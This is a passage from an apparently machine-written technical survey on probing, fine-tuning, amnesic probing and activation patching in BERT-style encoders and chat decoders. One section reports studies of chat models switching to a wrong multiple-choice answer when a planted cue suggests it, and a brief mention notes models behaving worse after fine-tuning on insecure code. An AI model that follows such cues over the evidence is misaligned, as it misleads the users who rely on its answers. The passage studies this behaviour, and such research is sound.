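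Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text classification datasets. Again, training the head first gave better results on both familiar and shifted data and changed the features less. They point to a second reason, the size of the head's weights *W*. If the features *h* change by Δ*h*, the scores change by WΔ*h*, so when the weights are large, a small change in the features is enough to correct the model's answers.

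On RTE, a small dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training the head alone increased the norm of its weights (their overall size) from 0.78 to 31. In ordinary fine-tuning, the norm ended at 0.78, almost unchanged. This suggests that the random head changed little and the backbone did most of the adapting, although the head's weights could have changed direction without changing size. If the head did change little, the arbitrary directions in the example above may matter throughout the fine-tuning of a text encoder, not only in the first few steps.

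A large head also tends to make predictions overconfident. Tomihari and Sato largely corrected this afterwards by dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels.

### Probing different parts of the same sentence

A probe can do better after fine-tuning even if the encoder has learned nothing new about language, as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They trained 390 linear probes on 12 pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders, all versions of BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

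One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, which requires information about word order, not just word counts. Mosbach and colleagues gave the probe either the vector of the opening marker, which the classifier's head takes as input, or the average of all the token vectors. The table shows the change in the probe's accuracy, in points, for the upper six layers after fine-tuning on CoLA (grammaticality) or SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews).

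| Encoder | CoLA, opening marker | CoLA, average of tokens | SST-2, opening marker | SST-2, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

After fine-tuning on CoLA, more information about word order can be read from the opening marker's vector, but at least two-thirds of this gain disappears when the average of the tokens' vectors is used instead. Most of the information must already have been in the other tokens' vectors, and fine-tuning moved it to where the head could use it. Mosbach and colleagues found direct signs of this in RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on CoLA, the opening marker drew on more of the sentence's tokens in the last three layers. This hardly happened when they fine-tuned with an averaging head instead.

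Fine-tuning can raise or lower a probe's score depending on which vector the probe uses. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on RTE, a probe for whether two clauses had swapped places gained 3.27 points using the opening marker's vector but lost 0.48 using the average of the token vectors. Fine-tuning rarely raised scores above those that averaging achieved on the pre-trained encoder.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to explain away, because they remain when the probe is given the average of the token vectors. Mosbach and colleagues also reattached the original output layer for predicting masked words to the fine-tuned encoders. Predictions got worse because of changes in the last layers, and more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. But the original output layer and the linear probe both need information in a particular form, so fine-tuning may have erased the information or only changed its form.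 The same doubt applies to the small changes that Merchant and colleagues found with edge probes, since probe accuracy can change without the encoder gaining or losing information.

### A thin layer over an intact ability

One way to tell whether fine-tuning has hidden an ability or erased it is to try to restore it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small decoders trained on artificial strings of letters so that they knew exactly which abilities the models had learned in pre-training.

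In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters during pre-training, and the letter was nearly always *a*. Fine-tuning then required it to count *b*. In many of the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred once more than *a*, so the model could count *a* and add one, a shortcut that fails on other strings.

When pre-training included almost no practice at counting *b*, the fine-tuned model usually succeeded only where the shortcut held. It also seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and lowered the score on the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*s from the model's middle layers. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the old ability largely intact and added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

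When pre-training included plenty of practice at counting *b*, the fine-tuned model learned to count it properly, provided that the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. Pre-training can therefore make a model less likely to rely on a shortcut by supplying a better feature. Because Jain and colleagues controlled what pre-training taught, their result offers support that probing can't for the view that pre-training supplies useful features and fine-tuning keeps them.

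The wrapper explanation holds best at low learning rates. The models were fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At a tenth, the old count became harder to recover in models that had learned the shortcut.

They also tried a more realistic case, with models trained on simple children's stories. After fine-tuning to stop it writing plot twists, one model still included a twist in 12% of its stories, the same as a control whose pre-training data had no twists. They then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the first model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, though the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, in which case the difference was nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. For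 the fine-tuned models, it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

### What a frozen backbone can show

The most direct test for a classifier is to train it twice, once with the backbone frozen and once with everything trainable. If the frozen version does well, its performance comes from the backbone's pre-trained features, because training on the labels could not change them. This conclusion holds only if the head is small and the same head scores much lower on an untrained backbone or on word counts. Even then, the useful features may be shortcuts.

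If the frozen version does badly, the encoder may still contain the information. The head may read the wrong vector, as with the opening marker, or it may fail to learn from its training examples, as one of Tran and colleagues' adapters did on financial news.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a single score for how much of the performance comes from pre-training:

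(F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

"Random" is the same architecture with random weights, as in re-initialisation experiments. If the frozen model scores 70, the random one 40 and the fully fine-tuned one 80, the result is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75. A value near 1 is good evidence that the features came from pre-training. A value near 0 is ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have created the features or made existing ones readable.

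The formula also assumes that full fine-tuning gives the best score. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, show that it may not. They used Glot500-m, an encoder pre-trained on 511 languages, to separate yes-or-no questions from questions that use words such as "who" or "when". The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column is for the better of two classifiers given only weighted counts of word pieces.

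| Language | Word-piece counts | Frozen, best layer | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 | 74.1 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 | 91.8 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 | 73.6 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 | 91.1 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

The frozen encoder scored higher in five of the seven languages. In English it also beat the counts by almost 14 points, so its vectors contained useful information beyond which word pieces occur. In Korean it barely beat the counts, yet full fine-tuning added another 15 points. Testing only the frozen encoder might have suggested that it was nearly useless for Korean questions.

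Fine-tuning may degrade stable pre-trained features, as Kokot and Poelman suggest, but the Arabic result may just reflect poor training on fewer than 800 examples. Arabic often marks yes-or-no questions with a particular word, and counting word pieces was enough to score 97.4%, yet the fine-tuned encoder missed this easy cue in many sentences. The comparison also favoured the frozen encoder somewhat, since Kokot and Poelman report the best of its 12 layers. The classifier on the frozen encoder had a hidden layer, so it could have learned part of the task itself.

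### Fine-tuned language models

Recent tests on decoders show more clearly how features can change and still remain readable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from similar-sounding harmless ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two fine-tuned successors of each model.

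Fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates the two kinds of request by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probability that a probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one changed by no more than 0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. A probe only registers movement along its own weight vector, so much of the rotation may have gone in directions that it ignores. A large change by a geometric measure therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning replaced a feature. (On a second collection of requests, two of the four probes did only slightly better than a classifier that used the text alone, so some of what survived was probably information about alarming words.)

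Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with versions that their developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' vectors separated the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and the further training made the answers worse on average. The further training improved answers on a second task, judging whether statements with "not" in them were true. It largely corrected the poor answers of several base models, even though probes could already tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in those models.

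In both tasks, the main change was in how the models turned existing information into an answer. But Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another and traced this change to weights in the early layers for authorship and in the middle layers for negated statements. From about halfway up, the vectors of the tokens after the text carried the change, not those of the text itself. A decoder has to collect its answer in these later tokens, much as BERT collects it in the opening marker.

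Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. The model improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it systematically rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A probe trained on the base model with news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The labels had apparently exposed a feature that the model already had, and that feature gave reversed results on chats.

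## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Laubrock's probes, for example, could separate human-written texts from AI-written ones that the models misclassified. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers either train a model on data where the information cannot help, or change the information inside a trained model and see whether its answers change.

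### Properties that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, selected MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. They trained encoders on each set and, for comparison, trained the same encoders on equally many ordinary MNLI pairs. They then froze the encoders and trained a probe to predict the tense or number from new sentences in which it varied. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

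The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its token vectors. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: ordinary data | Pre-trained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
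| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant changed the probe's accuracy by less than a point. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since starting from random ones lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, though the probe still beat guessing. A probe would therefore have found tense whether or not the encoders trained on ordinary data used it, but this doesn't show that they ignored it.

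The selection was imperfect because the parser-based rules agreed with the labels in the probing data only 88 to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past" set. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial test that avoids this problem. A network had to judge whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, also contained a *c*. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. None of the networks was a transformer, but a pre-trained transformer contains far more information that a given task doesn't need, so unused information is probably at least as serious a problem for probing there.

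### Removing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. For the removal they used iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove gender bias. The whole procedure works as follows:

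1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from the frozen vectors.
2. Replace each vector *h* with P*h*, its projection onto the null space of W. The null space contains all the vectors that W turns into zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again. Stop when a classifier does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
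4. Pass the final vectors to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions from the original vectors.

If the rows of W are independent, the projection matrix is

P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

Multiplying by W gives WP = 0, so the classifier's output is the same for every projected vector. When W is a single row w of length one, the formula becomes P*h* = *h* − (w·*h*)w. For *h* = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), so the first entry becomes zero and the second is unchanged. A real network usually stores traces of a property in several directions, so one round of projection is rarely enough to remove them all.

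Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses a property if removing it does more damage than removing random directions. They applied this test to the final layer of BERT-base, first with every word visible in the input. BERT reproduces 94% of the words correctly in that setting.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
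|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused at this point in the network. A probe finds them with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet removing them slightly improves word prediction. BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

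Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not predict use. Across the six properties, its rank correlation with the damage from removal is only about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). I would not rely on this figure, because with six properties only a correlation of almost 0.9 would be significant. The properties also fall in the same order whether ranked by damage or by the number of directions removed, so the damage may partly reflect how much of the vector is left. If we subtract the damage from removing random directions, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.6, which isn't significant either. The phrase-boundary result shows that a model may not use a property even when a probe predicts it accurately, but six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and use are unrelated. Belinkov cites one study, by Lovering and colleagues, that found a link between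 how easily a probe extracts a property and how much a model relies on it.

BERT predicted hidden words with 57% accuracy. Removing information about 12 part-of-speech tags lowered this to 33%, while removing random directions left it at 55%. Accuracy fell mainly on function words, from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but it fell only 9 points for nouns. After the removal, BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" where the text had "and". So BERT seems to rely on grammatical information to predict the kinds of words that make up a pattern like should-because.

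Elazar and colleagues then removed the same tags from one layer at a time. For hidden words, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could read the tags accurately only near the top of the network. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) reports a similar mismatch in the decoder GPT-2. When Lin trained GPT-2 from scratch on a decision task, switching off parts of the first layer hurt most, yet the model's response was harder to decode from that layer than from the others. A layer can therefore supply information that later layers use, even when a probe cannot easily read the answer from it.

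### What removal leaves behind and what it destroys

The projection removes only what a linear classifier can find. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85%. Later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they may be able to use what remains. Later layers can also rebuild a removed property from other information. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. A small effect on behaviour after removing a property is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

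A large effect may not be evidence of use either, because iterative projection also damages other information. Removing up to 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves little of them. Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the correct dependency labels back to BERT and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the projection had removed more than the labels.

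*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and also tested mean projection, a gentler method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). For each label, mean projection removes a single direction, the difference between the average of the vectors with that label and the average of the rest. It removes 41 directions for dependency labels, compared with 779 for the repeated projections. The table shows word accuracy after each kind of removal. Before any removal, it was 94.1%.

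| Property removed | Iterative projection | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for two of the three properties, so by the original rule there was no evidence that BERT used those two properties. With mean projection, removing the real directions clearly did more damage every time, and a linear probe could hardly recover the properties afterwards. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave the same pattern with smaller losses. These results come from single runs, but the contrast with random directions is large. BERT does seem to use dependency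 labels, though removing them causes a loss of 7 to 15 points instead of more than 80.

Gentler removal also doesn't solve the problem that properties are correlated in real text. Suppose the first entry of *h* encodes negation words such as "nobody", the second encodes whether two sentences contradict each other, and a classifier for contradictions uses only the second. To remove negation, we need the direction w = (1, 0). But contradictions often contain negation, so training a probe on such data might give w = (0.8, 0.6) instead. Projecting out this direction from *h* = (2, 1) leaves (0.24, −0.32). The second entry has changed sign, so the classifier gets the answer wrong although it never used negation.

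Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can tilt in this way even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. They also tested this on a version of MNLI, fine-tuning RoBERTa to detect contradictions using only examples with the same value for negation, so that it had no reason to rely on negation. They then used iterative projection to remove negation, with training data in which negation and contradiction were associated to different degrees. Whenever the two were associated at all, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded from this drop that the classifier relied on negation.

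Comparing with random directions doesn't expose this error, because a random direction is unlikely to align with the task's features. Mean projection can make the same error. If negated sentences are more often contradictions, the average vectors differ in both negation and task label, and the method removes both differences. A better safeguard is to balance the data so that the property is unrelated to the task label. In the MNLI experiment, the classifier didn't collapse when the data were balanced.

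Researchers can also change a property instead of removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) had BERT fill the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They altered its vectors so that the subject appeared plural, which should make "lock" more likely than "locks". They then used separate probes, trained on other data, to check whether the subject's number had changed completely and whether the other noun's number had stayed the same. Every method they tried involved a tradeoff between these two goals, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that switched the number were much more reliable than methods that removed it, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's answers. Still, these checks also rely on probes, so they can miss damage that the probes can't detect.

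### Planted cues in chat models

Activation patching avoids the need for a probe by comparing two runs of one model on nearly identical inputs. The most detailed recent example is *Many Biases, One Circuit*, in which Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied decoders trained as chat assistants. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a planted cue, which is text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. Some prompts included the sentence "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong. Others made it appear that the model had already chosen the wrong option, mentioned an irrelevant detail about that option, or included a worked example that answered the same question wrongly. The models switched to the wrong option on 4% to 98% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model and the cue.

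The patching concerns attention heads. Each transformer layer has several, and each one computes its own weighted average over the tokens, which is how information moves between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question without the cue, and store each attention head's output at the last token, where the answer begins.
2. Run the model on the question with the cue, but replace one attention head's output at the last token with the stored one.
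3. Count how many of the switched answers return to the correct option.
4. Rank the attention heads by this count, then replace the outputs of the top eight together on other questions.

In three of five models, the top eight attention heads reversed most of the switches across all four kinds of cue: 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test cases had also been used to select the heads. In a larger Qwen model, the top eight reversed only 44%. The different kinds of cue seem to share a mechanism, because eight heads chosen without one kind of cue still reversed 60 to 98% of the switches it caused in the two models tested.

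Patching gives better evidence of use than a probe can, because the replacement changes the answer. It is also less destructive than projection, since the new values come from a real run of the same model. But patching replaces everything about an attention head's output that the cue changed, so it shows where the cue's influence passes but not what information is involved. No single attention head was essential, either. In four of the five models, disabling the most important head that Gupta and colleagues found reduced switching by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head.

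### Before or after chat training

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether this mechanism came from pre-training or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which is the same question as whether fine-tuning exposes features in an encoder or creates them. They had each model from before and after the later training, so they could move parts from one version to the other.

An attention head first computes how much weight token *i* gives to token *j*:

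aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the attention head derives from the two tokens, called the query and the key, and d is their length. It then averages a third set of vectors, the values, using these weights, and a further matrix of output weights transforms the result.

In the first test, Gupta and colleagues copied the pre-trained model's query and output weights into the chat model for six important attention heads. If chat training had built cue-following into these weights, the copy should have reduced it. In Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of cued questions answered with the wrong option was 0.80 before the copy and 0.81 to 0.82 after it. Copying weights can change behaviour in this setting, since that share rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when they copied the chat model's first 12 layers into the pre-trained model.

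The copied attention heads still received their input from the chat model's other layers, so the test only shows that these particular weights don't account for the difference. Comparing behaviour is more informative. In the chat format, four of the six pre-trained models answered hardly any questions correctly. This left few correct answers for a cue to change, so the pre-trained models seemed not to follow cues. When both versions of Llama received the questions as plain text, the pre-trained version switched its answer on 75% of the questions that both could answer, and the chat version on 58%. Training significantly reduced switching in four of the six models. The pre-trained models already tended to follow cues, but the unfamiliar format hid this, much as the opening marker can hide what an encoder's other vectors contain.

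A little training was enough to bring out the tendency. Gupta and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the pre-trained Llama on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In the chat format, the wrong-answer share rose to between 0.86 and 0.94, above the 0.80 of Tulu-3-8B's first assistant version, which had learned from 939,000 examples. Patching the eight attention heads found earlier in Meta's chat version of Llama reversed 54 to 73% of the new switches. Even 200 programming examples raised the wrong-answer share similarly. The examples may mostly have taught the model to answer in the chat format, after which it followed cues as it already did in plain text. This fits the evidence, but the ability to answer in the chat format is hard to separate from the ability to follow cues, because the briefly tuned models still answered fewer questions correctly than the full assistant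 did.

### Swapping attention between training stages

Chat training has several stages. In Tulu-3 and another public model series, OLMo-2, the developers released the model both before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured a cue's effect as

S = p(wrong option with the cue) − p(wrong option without it)

The effect grew slightly during the final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. For suggestions of varying strength, S rose by about 0.07 in each of the two smaller models.

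To find out where the change occurred, they ran both versions of a model on the same prompt and recorded all their attention weights aᵢⱼ. They then ran each version again with the other's attention weights in six middle layers and its own weights everywhere else. The share of the difference that moved with the attention is

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

M is 1 if the swap gives one version the other's full sensitivity to the cue, and 0 if the swap has no effect. M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models and both directions, and the swap didn't change the answers to questions without a cue. So most of the small increase came from changes in the attention weights between tokens in those layers.

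Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb the answers, so Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that swapping the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set. Tulu failed this test at first because some random sets of layers moved 63 to 74% of the difference. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains the most important attention head from the patching experiments, but the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results. They then drew 20 new random sets per model that excluded layer 17 and the other layers already implicated, and every set moved less than 30%. The new controls support a somewhat weaker claim, that the change lies in the middle of the network, including layer 17 in Tulu, but not specifically in the six layers first chosen.

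The paper lists thirteen such advance rules that the results did not meet, which is unusually candid but also a reason to treat the finer details with caution. The swaps cover only one pair of versions from each of two model series. The mechanism also seems to matter much less outside multiple choice. When the models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching the important attention heads reversed 16% of the switches in the smallest Gemma and 7% in Llama, where the effect was barely more than that of patching random heads. The mechanism appears to follow correct cues as readily as wrong ones. In the smallest Gemma, reducing the attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its original level removed about three-quarters of both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from correct ones.

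### The same test on an encoder

None of these interventions requires a decoder. In BERT, the natural place to apply them is the opening marker, [CLS], which plays the role of the last token in a chat model. A researcher could start with an MNLI classifier and compare the HANS pair in which the doctor and the lawyer trade places with a pair whose second sentence repeats the first. Both inputs contain the same words, so if patching an attention head's stored output from one input into the other changes the label, that head must carry information about word order. With planted cues, however, patching can't rule out that a model just copies a letter from the prompt.

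The next step would be to restore the pre-trained weights of those attention heads, or to run the classifier with the pre-trained encoder's attention weights in some of its layers. If the classifier still distinguishes the two inputs, it doesn't depend on what fine-tuning changed there. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the restored part may no longer fit the layers around it. Laubrock's models with mixed layers have the same weakness. Restoring randomly chosen attention heads, or the same number of layers elsewhere, would show how much damage a mismatch alone causes.

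Encoders pose a particular difficulty because a pre-trained encoder, unlike a pre-trained chat model, can't answer questions in plain text and produces no labels until someone adds a head. A head trained on the frozen backbone would produce labels, but it may do badly if the opening marker contains little information before fine-tuning. The closest equivalent to answering in plain text is predicting masked words, which the encoder learned to do in pre-training.

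The 100 BERT classifiers that McCoy and colleagues trained would suit a swap even better, because they all have working heads and share the same pre-trained weights. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that reverse the subject and object. Running the worst classifier with the best one's attention weights, a few layers at a time, would show whether the difference lies in how the tokens exchange information or in how the later layers and the head use it.

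## When does a model follow a general cue and when a shortcut?

A BERT classifier that fails on the HANS pairs may still have a backbone that represents who visited whom, so the first two views are compatible. Pre-training can supply a general cue, and fine-tuning can leave it unused because a shortcut fits the labels about as well.

Researchers train a classifier on examples where the general cue and the shortcut always agree, then test it on examples where they disagree to see which one it follows.

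### One set of sentences

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built 20 tasks this way. In one, the general cue is that the main verb ends in "-ing" and the shortcut is that the sentence contains "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
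| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

Every sentence contains one verb in "-ing", so the classifier has to identify the main verb. Checking the first verb works for these training sentences but fails on the test sentences, where another verb comes before the main one.

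Both rules fit the training labels perfectly. On the test sentences, a classifier that follows the main verb is always right, and one that follows "the" is always wrong. Accuracy near zero therefore indicates a shortcut, while accuracy near 50% suggests the classifier follows neither rule consistently. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) makes the same point about small transformers trained on number sequences.

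Warstadt and colleagues scored the test answers with the Matthews correlation,

score = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the correct answers for labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN count the sentences wrongly given labels 1 and 0. The score is 1 for a classifier that always follows the general cue and −1 for one that always follows the shortcut. With 100 test sentences per label and 80 of each correct, it is (6,400 − 400)/10,000 = 0.6.

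They also mixed a few separating examples into the training data, such as the first training sentence with "some vase" in place of "the vase", still labelled 1. The number of these examples needed to change a classifier's behaviour shows how strongly it favours the shortcut.

### Encoding a feature and preferring it

The 20 tasks pair four linguistic features with five surface features. The linguistic features are the form of the main verb, whether the sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb, whether it contains an adjective, and whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep" or like "Sue is likely to sleep". In these examples, "eager" describes Sue, but "likely" describes her sleeping. The surface features are sentence length, title-style capitalisation, and three that depend on whether or where "the" appears.

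Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. As a control, they first fine-tuned every model on each feature alone and discarded a model's later results for any feature it couldn't learn.

| Words of pre-training text | Linguistic features learned well in the controls | Separating examples, out of 10,000, at which the linguistic feature starts to win |
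|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 of 4 | switch incomplete even at 100 |
| 10 million | 2 of 4 | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | 4 of 4 | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | 4 of 4 | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | 4 of 4 | partly switched with none |

The models could learn all four linguistic features after pretraining on 100 million words. When no training examples separated these features from the surface feature, only RoBERTa-base showed any regular preference for them, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The models thus needed between 10 and 300 times as much text to prefer the linguistic features as to encode them.

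The preference also depended on which linguistic feature was paired with which shortcut. Most models ignored sentence length even without examples that separated the two features, but they tended to rely on title-style capitals. When the shortcut was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature.

The gap between encoding a feature and preferring it may be smaller for harder features. Warstadt and colleagues left out several linguistic features because their models didn't encode them in early trials. Only RoBERTa-base could learn one of these, whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings. Choosing features that small models can learn makes encoding look easier than it is for the features left out.

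The last step of the comparison also relies on a single model, RoBERTa-base. A different team trained it, and its training text included news, web pages and stories as well as the books and Wikipedia articles used for the other 12 models. The kind of text, as well as the amount, may have affected its preference.

The controls don't show that pre-training supplied the features, either. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, and none of the 13 had random weights, so the labels could have taught some of what the controls measured. The differences in preference are better evidence about pre-training, because every model received the same labelled examples. (The models trained on 1 million words were also smaller than the rest.)

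Later results on the same tasks mostly agree. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, gives mostly negative scores. More text usually raised the scores, but ELC-BERT, an encoder with a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average, so architecture can evidently make up for some of the missing text.

The preference may not grow steadily, though. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took checkpoints from many points in a decoder's pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure computer code. Some of the resulting models behaved worse on unrelated questions and others slightly better, and the direction changed repeatedly as pre-training went on. Warstadt and colleagues had three models or fewer for each amount of pre-training text, so they could have missed such swings.

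### Predicting which cue wins

The amount of pre-training only crudely predicts whether a model will follow a shortcut, since the same RoBERTa resists one shortcut and follows another. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested a more specific hypothesis, that it depends on how easily the model can learn the general cue and the shortcut, and on how many training examples separate the two.

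They measured ease by description length, which Voita and Titov had used for probes. Fewer bits mean an easier feature. Their tasks required judging whether a sentence is grammatical, with a shortcut added to the grammatical sentences. In one, the verb must agree with its subject, and the grammatical sentences begin with particular words such as "often". The two measurements use different comparisons:

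1. For the shortcut, the classifier separates ungrammatical sentences with "often" from ungrammatical ones without it, so grammar can't help.
2. For the general cue, it separates grammatical sentences with "often" from ungrammatical ones with it, so "often" can't help.
3. Relative ease is the bits for the shortcut divided by the bits for the general cue. Above 1, the general cue is the easier one.

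For BERT, the shortcut (the word "often") took 12 bits and agreement took 150, a shortcut-to-agreement ratio of 0.08. BERT should therefore follow "often" until many training examples contradict it. In another agreement task, the shortcut took 305 bits and agreement took 113, a ratio of 2.7. The shortcut in that task seems to be that the verb also agrees with the nearest noun, which is itself a grammatical pattern and hard to detect. BERT should learn real agreement there even if both rules give the same answer in every training example.

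Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 sentences per task. They varied the share of separating examples, here ungrammatical sentences that contain the shortcut, from 0% to 50%. The models solved the task correctly without any such examples when the general cue was easier, but needed far more of them when the shortcut was much easier.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and a model's average test score across the tasks. A negative number in the first column means that models scored higher when the general cue took fewer bits.

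| Model | Bits for the general cue | Bits for the shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
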